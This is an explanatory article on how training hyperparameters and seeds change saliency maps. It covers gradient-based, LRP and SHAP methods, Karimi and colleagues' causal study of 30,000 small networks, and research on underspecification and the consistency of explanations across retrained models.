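# How training hyperparameters change saliency maps, and how to control for them

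## What is a saliency map, and why would training settings affect it?

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. For a photograph, the parts are pixels or regions, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the image. For a text, the parts are words. Developers use saliency maps to look for mistakes that don't show up in accuracy figures. For example, a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays might rely on a marker that one hospital places in the corner of its films, and high scores in that corner would be a warning sign of this.

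A saliency map depends on the trained model it is computed from, so anything that changes the model can change the map. That includes hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Two people can train the same kind of network on the same photographs with different settings and get different maps for the same picture of a cat.

### How settings become weights

A classifier takes an input x and returns a score for each possible class; the class with the highest score is its prediction. In a neural network the input passes through layers of simple units, and the weights, adjustable numbers that can run into the millions, control how strongly each unit feeds into the next layer. Training starts from random weights and corrects them step by step. At each step the training program compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and expresses the error as one number,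 the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would grow if that weight grew, and moves every weight in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · (gradient of the loss)

The learning rate η scales the step. For example, a model with only two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, might be trained on a single example, x = (1, 2), for which the right output is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to the weights is the error, f(x) − 1, times (1, 2). Starting from weights (0.5, 0), the model outputs 0.5. One step with η = 0.2 moves the weights to (0.6, 0.2), where the output is 1. With η = 0.1, the step ends at (0.55, 0.1), and every further step halves the remaining error. With η above 0.4, each step overshoots so far that the error grows.

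The batch size is the number of training examples over which the program averages the gradient for one step. Smaller batches give noisier steps. The optimizer is the update rule. Plain gradient descent uses the line above, while an optimizer such as Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each weight its own step size. Regularization methods keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Initialization sets the starting weights, which can matter even when everything else is equal. If the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) instead of (0.5, 0), training ends at (0.2, 0.4) instead of (0.6, 0.2), although both pairs output 1 for the training example.

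The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It determines which starting weights the initialization recipe produces and the order of the training examples. Unlike with other settings, nobody expects one seed to be better than another. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) bases its study of 30,000 small networks on the fact that, for a given dataset and seed, the hyperparameters fully determine the weights, and through them both the prediction and the explanation.

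### Six ways to compute a map

Write S(x) for the score of the class under explanation. The simplest map is the gradient of S with respect to the input, where training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights:

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Each pixel's value is how much a tiny change in that pixel would change S. Such maps look grainy, and they can give a value of zero to an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

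SmoothGrad deals with the graininess. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates meaninglessly over changes too small for a human to see, so they add random noise to the image n times and average the n gradient maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with the noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, removes the blind spot. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for an absent input, often a black image, and the method accumulates gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

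IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full increase in the output. In general, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′).

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with regions instead of pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter k in the last convolutional layer yields a feature map Aₖ, a coarse grid of Z cells (14 × 14 in some networks) that records where the filter responds. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

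αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), and map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score itself backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with S(x) as the relevance of the output unit. Every unit k then passes its relevance Rₖ down to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, which is its activation aᵢ times the connecting weight wᵢₖ:

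Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

The total stays the same from layer to layer. The sum in the denominator can come close to zero, so a common variant, the ε-rule, adds a term ε with the same sign as the sum to keep the denominator away from zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies this rule to images of tissue.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. Let v(T) be the model's expected output given only the values of the features in a set T. The SHAP score of feature i is the average change in v when i joins the features already present, over all orders of joining. With M features, and T running over all sets of the others:

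φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so for images the software has to approximate.

On the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ all of this reduces to arithmetic. The gradient map is (w₁, w₂) for every input, which leaves SmoothGrad's averaging nothing to do. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and LRP both give (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). SHAP gives wᵢ times the distance of xᵢ from its average, provided the features are independent. Grad-CAM does not apply, since the model has no convolutional layer. For x = (1, 2), the two training runs described above produce these maps:

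| Method | Weights (0.6, 0.2) | Weights (0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| LRP | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| SHAP, if both features average 0 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |

Both models output 1 for this input, but the top-ranked feature changes from x₁ to x₂ under every method. The maps should differ because the models are different functions. For x = (2, 2), one outputs 1.6 and the other outputs 1.2.

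### The parameter randomization test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) start from the same linear function and require that a saliency map change when the network's weights change. The weights hold whatever the network has learned, so a map that doesn't depend on them cannot help anyone debug the network.

Their test starts with a trained network and its saliency map for an image. They replace the output layer's weights with random values, recompute the map, and compare it with the original. They then randomize each earlier layer in turn, comparing maps at every step, until no learned weights remain. They also ran a version that randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the backward pass, produced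 nearly the same map for a randomized network as for a trained one, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM.

In Integrated Gradients maps for Inception v3, an image network, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. But the ranking of pixels by signed score lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers lost their weights, a change that anyone judging by eye could have missed. The outline remained because the formula includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which makes the image show up in the map whatever the weights are.

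A high similarity score does not always mean that a method ignores the weights, though. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the standard structural similarity index, citing Binder and colleagues (2023), who showed that structure from the input and the scale of the activations survive randomization from the top down and can keep scores misleadingly high. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a later version of the test by Hedström and colleagues that makes the comparison more stable by averaging over noisy copies of the input. The test is established enough that the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes its result, or that of a companion test in which the network trains on shuffled labels. The checklist also advises against basing strong claims about a model on a method whose output barely depends on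 the weights.

Passing this test is still a low bar, because it compares a trained network with a scrambled one, whereas changing the learning rate produces two trained networks that may be about equally good. A method's maps can change when the network is scrambled and still change too little, or for the wrong reasons, between two trained networks.

### Settings that belong to the method

Saliency methods have their own settings, such as the noise level σ and sample count n in SmoothGrad, the baseline in Integrated Gradients, and the blur radius in methods that blur parts of the image and measure the change in the score. Papers often call these hyperparameters too, but they change the map without changing the network's weights. For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise at 10 to 20% of the pixel range when explaining an image balanced sharpness against structure, with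 little visible gain beyond 50 samples. They also found that adding noise to the images during training sharpened the maps. This training noise is a training hyperparameter because it leads to different weights.

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied only the settings of the saliency methods, using 1,735 photographs and four fixed classifiers. One method slides a square patch over the image and records how the class score changes. Widening or narrowing a 53-pixel patch by one pixel left the maps looking nearly identical. But for the two standard classifiers, the measure of how well the maps located the main object varied with a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean.

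They also found that raising n made the SmoothGrad maps of a standard ResNet-50 up to about 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of a version trained to withstand adversarial noise. A setting that makes maps prettier can therefore make two networks look more alike than they are. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) argues that explanations should ideally be insensitive to such settings. Many methods fall well short of that, so a study of training settings has to keep the method settings the same throughout, including the method's random seed if it has one.

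### Core features, bias features and reliance

Researchers often plant a feature whose role they know, because real images are not already divided into x₁ and x₂. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* compares cat-and-dog classifiers whose training data had a watermark on 0%, 50% or 100% of the cat images. The core feature is the property that defines the label, here the animal's appearance. The watermark is a bias feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with being a cat. Bias strength (ρ) is how closely the bias feature correlates with the label, here the share of cat images with a watermark.

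Reliance is how much a model's predictions change when a feature changes, and it can be measured without a saliency method. Covering the watermarked corner of a cat picture with a black box made the 100% classifier switch its prediction to "dog", and it classified almost all images without watermarks as dogs.

Bias strength is a property of the data and does not determine how much a model relies on the bias feature. Suppose shape and watermark always agree in training, each scoring +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Linear models with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) on the two features then give the same output for every training image. Their outputs differ when the features disagree or the watermark is covered.

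A saliency map also cannot replace the measurement. In the 50% case, the model classified many cats without watermarks as dogs, probably because the watermark was missing, but very few of their maps highlighted the empty corner.

### Three possible causes of a changed map

If someone retrains a classifier with a higher learning rate and the saliency map moves from the cat's ears to the watermark, the new model may well rely on different features. Covering the watermark in the image and comparing how each model's prediction changes would test this.

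The method may instead have responded to something irrelevant to the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues note that two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input, and training may arrive at either. Gradients and Integrated Gradients are identical for two such networks, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as sharing this property. LRP does not share it, because it divides relevance at the internal units, so its maps can differ between networks that behave identically. Grad-CAM also uses internal feature maps, and its maps are not guaranteed to match either. Maps can also depend more on the image than on the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that watermarks were highlighted whether or not training had made them informative.

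The change could also be seed noise. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) shows gradient and Integrated Gradients maps from several models trained identically except for the seed, and the maps visibly differ. The heatmap on the cat might have moved just as far if only the seed had changed. Such a difference can be real, because models trained from two seeds may rely on different features, as the models with weights (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) do. But with one model per learning rate, nobody can tell whether the learning rate contributed to the change.

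## Do hyperparameters cause explanations to change?

Hyperparameters affect a model's weights, and a saliency map depends on those weights, so hyperparameters do change explanations. This doesn't tell us how large the changes are, or whether a map changes because the prediction changed or for some other reason. Karimi and colleagues (ICML 2023) tried to answer these questions with tools that statisticians use to analyse drug trials.

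Comparing networks that people have already trained would not be enough to show which hyperparameter changes the saliency maps. Developers who choose the Adam optimizer often also choose a lower learning rate. If the maps from their networks differ from those of networks trained with plain gradient descent, the cause could be the optimizer, the learning rate, or both.

### The causal graph

Karimi and colleagues start by drawing a graph of what can influence what. It has four variables: the hyperparameters H, the input image X, the prediction Y and the explanation E. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second even if everything else stays the same. The arrows are:

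- H → Y and X → Y, because the prediction depends on how the developer trained the network and on the image.
- H → E and X → E, because the same is true of the saliency map.
- Y → E, because a saliency method explains the score of one class, usually the class that the network predicted.

Hyperparameters can therefore affect the explanation in two ways. Suppose a higher learning rate makes a network classify a picture as "dog" instead of "cat". The software then computes a map for the dog score instead of the cat score. The part of the map's change that comes from this switch is mediated influence, because it passes through the prediction. If the network still predicts "cat" but the heatmap moves from the ears to the tail, the influence is direct, at least in the graph's sense of the word.

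The causal graph has no arrow into H, the hyperparameters, which assumes that nothing affecting the predictions or the maps also affected the choice of hyperparameters. A developer who lowers the learning rate after seeing a messy heatmap would violate this assumption.

### Treatment effects

Yₕ(x) is the prediction that a network trained with hyperparameters h would make for image x, and Eₕ(x) is the explanation of that prediction. Statisticians call such quantities potential outcomes. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so doctors see only one of that patient's two potential outcomes. Researchers can train the same network more than once with different hyperparameters, so they can see several potential outcomes for the same image. But eight hyperparameters with five values each give 390,625 combinations, so most potential outcomes still go unobserved.

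To study one hyperparameter, split h into that hyperparameter and all the others, r. The treatment effect of setting it to a instead of b, for image x, is the difference between the two potential outcomes, averaged over the other hyperparameters:

effect on Y = average over r of [ Y₍a, r₎(x) − Y₍b, r₎(x) ]

The effect on the explanation has the same form, with E in place of Y. The value b serves as the control group, and the researcher chooses which value to use.

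Averaging over the other settings keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary choice of them, but it can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose that raising the learning rate lifts the score for the correct class from 0.2 to 0.6 with plain gradient descent, but lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2 with Adam. The average effect of the learning rate is then zero, even though it changes the score by 0.4 with either optimizer.

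### A distance in place of subtraction

Subtraction works when the outcome is one number. A saliency map for a 32 × 32 pixel image has 1,024 numbers, and a prediction over ten classes has ten. Subtracting two maps gives another 1,024 numbers, which are not directly comparable to a change in ten class scores. Karimi and colleagues therefore replace subtraction with a kernel-based distance.

A kernel k(a, b) is a function that scores how similar two objects are. Mathematically it is an inner product between transformed versions of the objects, φ(a) and φ(b), which usually live in a much larger space. There is no need to compute the transformed versions, because their squared distance follows from the kernel alone:

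D(a, b) = ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖² = k(a, a) − 2k(a, b) + k(b, b)

With the RBF kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), an object's similarity to itself is 1, so the distance becomes

D(a, b) = 2 − 2·exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

It is 0 for identical objects and approaches 2 as they move apart. The constant γ determines how quickly this happens.

For example, the two linear models with weights (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) both output 1 for x = (1, 2), so the distance between their predictions is 0. Their gradient maps are their weights. The squared difference between the maps is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2, and with γ = 1 the distance is 2 − 2·exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.36. For x = (2, 2), the outputs are 1.6 and 1.2, so the distance between the predictions is 2 − 2·exp(−0.16) ≈ 0.30. The maps don't change, so their distance is still 0.36.

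The distance between maps depends on the choice of γ. With γ = 100, the distance between the same two maps would be almost exactly 2, as would the distance between most other pairs. Comparing the raw size of an effect on E with the raw size of an effect on Y is therefore not very informative. Checking whether the two effects rise and fall together is safer.

The distance D also has no direction. It is the same whether a higher learning rate moves the heatmap from the cat's ears to the watermark or from the watermark to the ears. Determining whether a setting makes a network's maps better or worse therefore requires another measurement.

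### The networks

Karimi and colleagues did not train the networks themselves. They used a collection that Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, had built for a different purpose, which was to find out whether a program can predict a network's accuracy by looking only at its weights. (It can, very well.)

All the networks have the same architecture: three convolutional layers with 16 filters each, then an averaging step and a final layer that produces ten class scores. This makes 4,970 weights, of which 170 are in the final layer. Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 30,000 such networks on each of four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). They converted the colour images to greyscale so that one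 architecture would fit all four. For every network they drew the settings at random and independently of each other:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | Plain gradient descent, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.05, on a logarithmic scale |
| Weight decay | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², on a logarithmic scale |
| Dropout rate | 0 to 0.7 |
| Initialization recipe | One of five |
| Variance of the starting weights | 0.001 to 0.5, on a logarithmic scale |
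| Activation function | ReLU or hyperbolic tangent |
| Share of the training data used | 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% |

RMSProp is another optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. On a logarithmic scale, as many learning rates fall between 0.0005 and 0.005 as between 0.005 and 0.05. The list doesn't include batch size, so the collection can't be used to study batch size.

Because the hyperparameters were drawn at random and independently of one another, comparing groups of networks can show the causal effect of each one. With three optimizers and 30,000 networks, about 10,000 networks use each optimizer. The Adam networks have about the same spread of learning rates, dropout and everything else in the table as the gradient-descent networks. If the two groups' predictions or maps differ on average by more than chance would produce, the optimizer must be the reason. Drug trials randomize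 patients for the same reason, to keep the healthier ones from ending up in one group.

Losing many subjects can also spoil a trial, but Unterthiner and colleagues discarded only 19 of the 120,000 networks. Training had failed numerically in these, for example because a gradient became infinite.

Karimi and colleagues then computed the networks' predictions for images from each dataset and explained those predictions with four saliency methods. They sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy, up to the top 1%, to see whether the results differ between poor and good networks.

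### Comparing the effect on Y with the effect on E

If an explanation is closely related to the prediction, then the more a hyperparameter change affects the prediction (Y), the more it should affect the explanation (E). Karimi and colleagues therefore correlate the effects on Y with the effects on E. For reference, they include an artificial method, "Identity", which uses the prediction itself as the explanation (E = Y), so the two effects are always equal and their correlation is 1.

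A second analysis separates the hyperparameters' direct influence on explanations from the influence mediated by predictions. Karimi and colleagues permute the predictions so that explanations are no longer paired with the predictions the network made. This removes the arrow from Y to E but keeps the arrow from H to E. Any remaining effect of the hyperparameters on the explanation is direct, and the difference from the unpermuted result indicates how much the prediction contributed.

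The hyperparameters had similar effects. The study is therefore evidence that training settings change explanations, but not that the learning rate changes them more than other settings do.

The correlations between the effects on Y and the effects on E were moderate at best, well short of the Identity reference. The gap was larger in the more accurate networks, which Karimi and colleagues emphasize because accurate models are the ones people are likely to deploy. In a workshop version of the paper, they also stress the finding that the relative direct influence of the prediction on the explanation is higher in the worst networks than in middling ones and decreases in the best ones, a pattern they call odd. The evidence for the top 1% of networks is less clear because the full paper's text and one of its figure captions are inconsistent.

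If a developer changes a training setting and the predictions hardly change, the saliency maps may still have changed considerably.

### The missing weights

These explanations don't follow the prediction, but that isn't enough to show that the methods are unreliable. That conclusion assumes a good explanation should follow the prediction, which doesn't account for the model's weights.

Karimi and colleagues leave the weights out of their graph. They argue that, for a given dataset and seed, the hyperparameters fully determine the weights, so a separate variable for the weights would add no information. This is right for the total effect. One can measure how much the maps change when someone switches from Adam to plain gradient descent whether or not the graph shows the weights as an intermediate step.

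Leaving the weights W out of the graph changes what "direct" means. With W included, the graph would have the arrows H → W, W → Y and W → E. The direct arrow from H to E would almost disappear, because hyperparameters affect the map almost entirely through the weights. (The activation function is an exception, since it remains part of the network after training.) What the smaller graph counts as direct influence on the explanation is therefore mostly the influence of the weights. A saliency map is supposed to depend on the weights, and Adebayo and colleagues rejected methods whose maps did not.

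The linear models illustrate the problem. For x = (1, 2), they make the same prediction, but their gradient maps differ by 0.36. In the causal graph, this difference is all direct influence, with no contribution from the prediction. Neither map is wrong, because the two models rely on different features. For x = (2, 2), the effect on the prediction rises from 0 to 0.30, while the effect on the map stays at 0.36. A study that compared the effects across these two inputs would find that the map does not change with the prediction at all, even though the gradient completely describes how a linear model responds to its inputs.

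So a correlation of 1 is a strange ideal. Identity reaches it by repeating the prediction, which doesn't show the user which pixels mattered. An explanation is useful partly because it can distinguish two networks that make the same prediction for different reasons, and any method that does this will have a correlation below 1.

This doesn't show that the four saliency methods are reliable. Some of the direct influence could still come from a method responding to differences between networks that don't affect their behavior, and the total direct influence doesn't show how much. Finding out would require measuring how much each network relies on particular features and checking whether the maps agree with those measurements.

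### What happens inside the accuracy groups

The finding about the more accurate networks has a separate problem. Unterthiner and colleagues assigned the hyperparameters at random across the whole collection, but accuracy depends on the hyperparameters, so sorting networks by accuracy can undo the randomization.

Suppose a network enters the top group if it uses Adam, has a high learning rate, or both. Every gradient-descent network in the group then has a high learning rate, while the Adam networks have both high and low ones. Comparing the two optimizers within the group would partly compare learning rates. The same could happen in the real collection, where Unterthiner and colleagues observed that the CIFAR10 networks trained with plain gradient descent performed much worse than those trained with Adam or RMSProp. The gradient-descent networks that reach a top group are therefore likely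 to be unusual in having favourable values for their other settings.

There is still a good reason for the grouping, because many networks in the collection learned almost nothing. On three of the four datasets, the most common accuracy is around 10%, which is what guessing would achieve with ten classes. On the fourth, SVHN, many networks seem to always predict the most frequent class. An average over the whole collection would therefore give little information about the networks that work.

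The failed networks may also explain part of the pattern across groups. A network that gives every image the same scores has a gradient of zero everywhere, so its gradient map is blank. Both its prediction and its map will differ from those of a network that has learned something. A group with both kinds of network can therefore show a fairly close link between effects on Y and effects on E, for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the explanations.

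Among the most accurate networks, a hyperparameter's effects on the prediction and on the saliency map can be less correlated. These networks are right about many of the same images, so their predictions vary less, and correlations tend to shrink when one of the two quantities varies less. Suppose the effect on the map is the sum of the effect on the prediction and an unrelated part, and that each of these two parts has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two effects is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the standard deviation of the effect on the prediction falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the correlation drops to about 0.45, even though the map depends on the prediction exactly as before.

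The Identity reference does not control for this, because its correlation is 1 however little the predictions vary. The gap would grow even if the saliency methods worked equally well in every group. Determining how much of the observed trend this explains would require comparing the spread of the effects in each group. Until then, the claim that explanations drift away from predictions as networks improve is plausible and has some support, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that hyperparameters affect maps at all.

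### Why no hyperparameter stood out

The similar effects of different hyperparameters could mean that they all matter about equally. They could also be a product of the averaging.

Experiments by Unterthiner and colleagues on the same collection suggest that combinations of hyperparameters matter a great deal, at least for accuracy. They trained a program to predict each network's accuracy from its hyperparameters and scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean. R² was between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on the dataset, when the program used the full set of hyperparameters, but only between 0.015 and 0.035 when it used the learning rate alone. The other hyperparameters did about as badly alone.

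The learning rate clearly affects how well a network trains, so these low values can't mean that it is unimportant. Its effect probably depends on the other settings, as in the example where a high rate helps with one optimizer and hurts with the other. If explanations behave like accuracy in this respect, averaging over all optimizers, dropout rates and initializations will make the individual hyperparameters look more alike than they are in any particular setup. A developer who always uses Adam with a dropout rate of 0.2 needs to know the effect of the learning rate under those settings rather than the average, but the collection contains few networks that match them closely.

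Differences between the maps at low and high learning rates could also reflect how far training had progressed, and might disappear if the slower networks had more time. Karimi and colleagues describe the networks as trained until convergence, but Unterthiner and colleagues trained every network for 86 epochs (passes through the training data) and deliberately did not wait for convergence. At a learning rate of 0.0005, plain gradient descent may still have been far from finished.

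### One seed

The collection contains no pair of networks that differ only in their seed. *dnn predict accuracy*, the notes that accompany the code and data, lists the same seed, 42, for every network. This made sense for Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, who wanted to test their accuracy predictor on networks it had not seen. If the test set had contained near-copies of the networks used to train the predictor, the predictor would have looked better than it was.

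In a causal study, the shared seed keeps differences between seeds from being mixed up with differences between hyperparameters. The argument about the weights also requires a fixed seed, because without one the hyperparameters would no longer determine the weights.

The drawback is that there is no baseline for seed noise. The distance D can't be negative, so any two networks that aren't identical get a positive value, and a positive effect might not exceed seed noise. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) found that saliency maps fluctuate considerably with training randomness, so the baseline is unlikely to be close to zero.

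The seed's effect on accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on saliency maps. In another collection of networks, with three seeds for each configuration, Unterthiner and colleagues found that the difference between training and test accuracy hardly depended on the seed. The variance of this difference was about 10⁻⁵ among networks that differed only in the seed, compared with 10⁻³ across all networks. Yet the results of Woerl and colleagues indicate that the seed's effect on the maps is not negligible.

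With only one seed, it is also impossible to tell from this collection how far the results depend on that seed. An effect measured exactly for networks that start from seed 42 could have a different size for seed 43. This is less of a worry for the broad findings, which average over thousands of configurations, than for a comparison between two networks.

### Small networks

The networks in this study have only 4,970 weights, and they classify photographs poorly. The best accuracy was 56% on CIFAR10 and 78% on SVHN. According to Unterthiner and colleagues, the smallest convolutional networks they know of that exceed 90% on CIFAR10 have around a million weights, 200 times as many, and also take colour images as input. The study's CIFAR10 networks are too inaccurate to deploy, so "more accurate" here means more accurate than very poor networks, and the trend may well not hold for the models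 that people use.

Network size may also affect how much the maps differ. The small networks did not overfit, even with only a tenth of the training data, and were about as accurate on new images as on the training images. Large networks usually have enough weights to fit their training data in many different ways. Hyperparameters could then have more influence on which solution training finds, and the maps could differ more than they do here. But large, well-trained networks may instead converge on similar features, so that their maps differ less, and we can't tell from the small networks which is true.

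Karimi and colleagues present their work as a first step. Their method is good. It draws the hyperparameters at random and measures their effect on the saliency map separately from their effect on the prediction, an approach that would be just as useful with larger networks, several seeds and the weights included in the graph.

### Later evidence

More recent studies with different designs also support the claim that explanations depend on training. *How to Probe* (2025) examines pre-trained networks, in which most of the weights come from earlier training on a general task and a small classification layer on top assigns the classes. How this layer was trained strongly affected the quality of the saliency maps, much more than the choice of pre-training scheme did, even though the layer held less than 10% of the weights. The finding held for several architectures, many saliency methods, and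 networks pre-trained with and without labels. It contradicts the assumption, which users of saliency methods tend to make, that they can apply these methods without regard to how the network was trained.

This is stronger evidence about the models people use than the results from small networks. It also gives a reason to doubt that all training choices affect explanations to a similar degree, since here a choice about a small part of the network has a larger effect than one about most of it.

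*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) examines adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it. The resulting maps were typically sparser and changed less when the input changed. But they could become less stable in another respect, changing noticeably under alterations that left the prediction the same. A step that smooths the feature maps inside the network was added to counteract this. The result fits the moderate correlations that Karimi and colleagues found, because here too the explanation changes while the prediction does not. It also shows why a single distance between maps is too crude a measure, since a distance without direction would not distinguish the property that adversarial training improved from the one it made worse.

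The learning rate does stand out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which measures a more specific outcome than the distance between two maps. That outcome is attribution sensitivity, or how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. Higher learning rates led to lower sensitivity, and the tendency grew stronger as the rate approached the point at which training diverges. Each run stopped when its training loss reached a set threshold, so that slow training would not distort the comparison, whereas the networks in the older collection all stopped after 86 epochs.

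## How different are the explanations of equally accurate models?

Equally accurate networks often have different saliency maps. Developers usually choose between hyperparameter settings by accuracy, and if two settings tie, they take either one and compute the maps afterwards. Their choice can therefore change the maps they get.

### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified when many different models fit the data equally well, so that details of training determine which one it produces. For example, if the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained only on x = (1, 2) with output 1, every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. These pairs include (1, 0), which ignores x₂, and (0, 0.5), which ignores x₁.

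More data narrow down the weights only if the features don't always vary together. A second example, x = (2, 4) with output 2, rules nothing out, because x₂ is again twice x₁. The example x = (2, 1) with output 1 would leave only the weights (⅓, ⅓). Ears, fur and whiskers nearly always appear together in photographs of cats, and a large network may have more weights than training images. Test accuracy doesn't show which features a model relies on either if the test images come from the same source, since the same features appear together there too.

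Labels constrain gradients even less than outputs do. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that for any two-class classifier and almost any choice of gradients, there is another classifier that assigns the same label to every input and has those gradients except close to the boundary between the classes. For example, suppose the label is "cat" when x₁ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Let the new score be sin(x₂) + 2 on the cat side and sin(x₂) − 2 on the dog side, with a steep ramp between them in a narrow strip around x₁ = 0. The score is always positive for cats and negative for dogs, so the label depends only on x₁. Outside the strip, though, the gradient is (0, cos x₂), so the gradient map assigns all the importance to x₂.

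This is consistent with the earlier point that two networks with the same output for every input have the same gradient map, because these two classifiers give the same labels but different scores. The proof shows only that such a pair exists, and training might never produce one. But Black and colleagues also found large differences in practice. On German Credit, a credit-risk dataset, models of similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of the five most important features.

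### Retraining the same network

*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) measured how much explanations change when the same architecture is retrained with a different seed, training data order or dropout rate, but the same train-test split. It used SHAP to explain the models and, for some of them, Integrated Gradients as well.

The experiments used two datasets: the MNIST handwritten digits and 77,483 chest X-rays, 47.2% of which were labelled for oedema (fluid in the lungs). The digit models ranged from a small fully connected network to ResNet18, a much larger convolutional one. The X-ray models were fine-tuned from DenseNet-121, a network already trained on other images. Accuracy on the digits barely varied. One convolutional network averaged 99.2% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points.

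To compare two trained models a and b, Watson and colleagues train a third model, a logistic regression, which receives one map at a time and has to tell whether it came from a or b. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. Its accuracy is M. If the two models' maps are indistinguishable, M is 0.5, the result of guessing, and if they are always distinguishable, M is 1. The consistency of a group of models is

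C = 1 − mean over pairs of 2·|M − 0.5|

so C is 1 when no pair can be told apart and 0 when every pair can. For two digit networks that differed only in their seed, M was 0.973. The distance from guessing is 0.473, twice that is 0.946, and C is about 0.05. The same calculation over all six pairs of four such networks also gives about 0.05.

These are the results for SHAP, averaged over the kinds of retraining tried for each model:

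| Model | Data | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 0.94 |
| Fully connected network | Digits | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network, two layers | Digits | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network, one layer | Digits | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | Chest X-rays | 0.34 |

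Watson and colleagues summarize this as about 33% consistency for deep networks and 94% for kernel methods. The kernel method here is the support vector machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to selected training images, using a kernel like the one behind the distance D. But the 33% is for one architecture on X-rays, and the 94% is for digits. On digits alone, the gap is much wider, at 94% against 0 to 7% for single networks.

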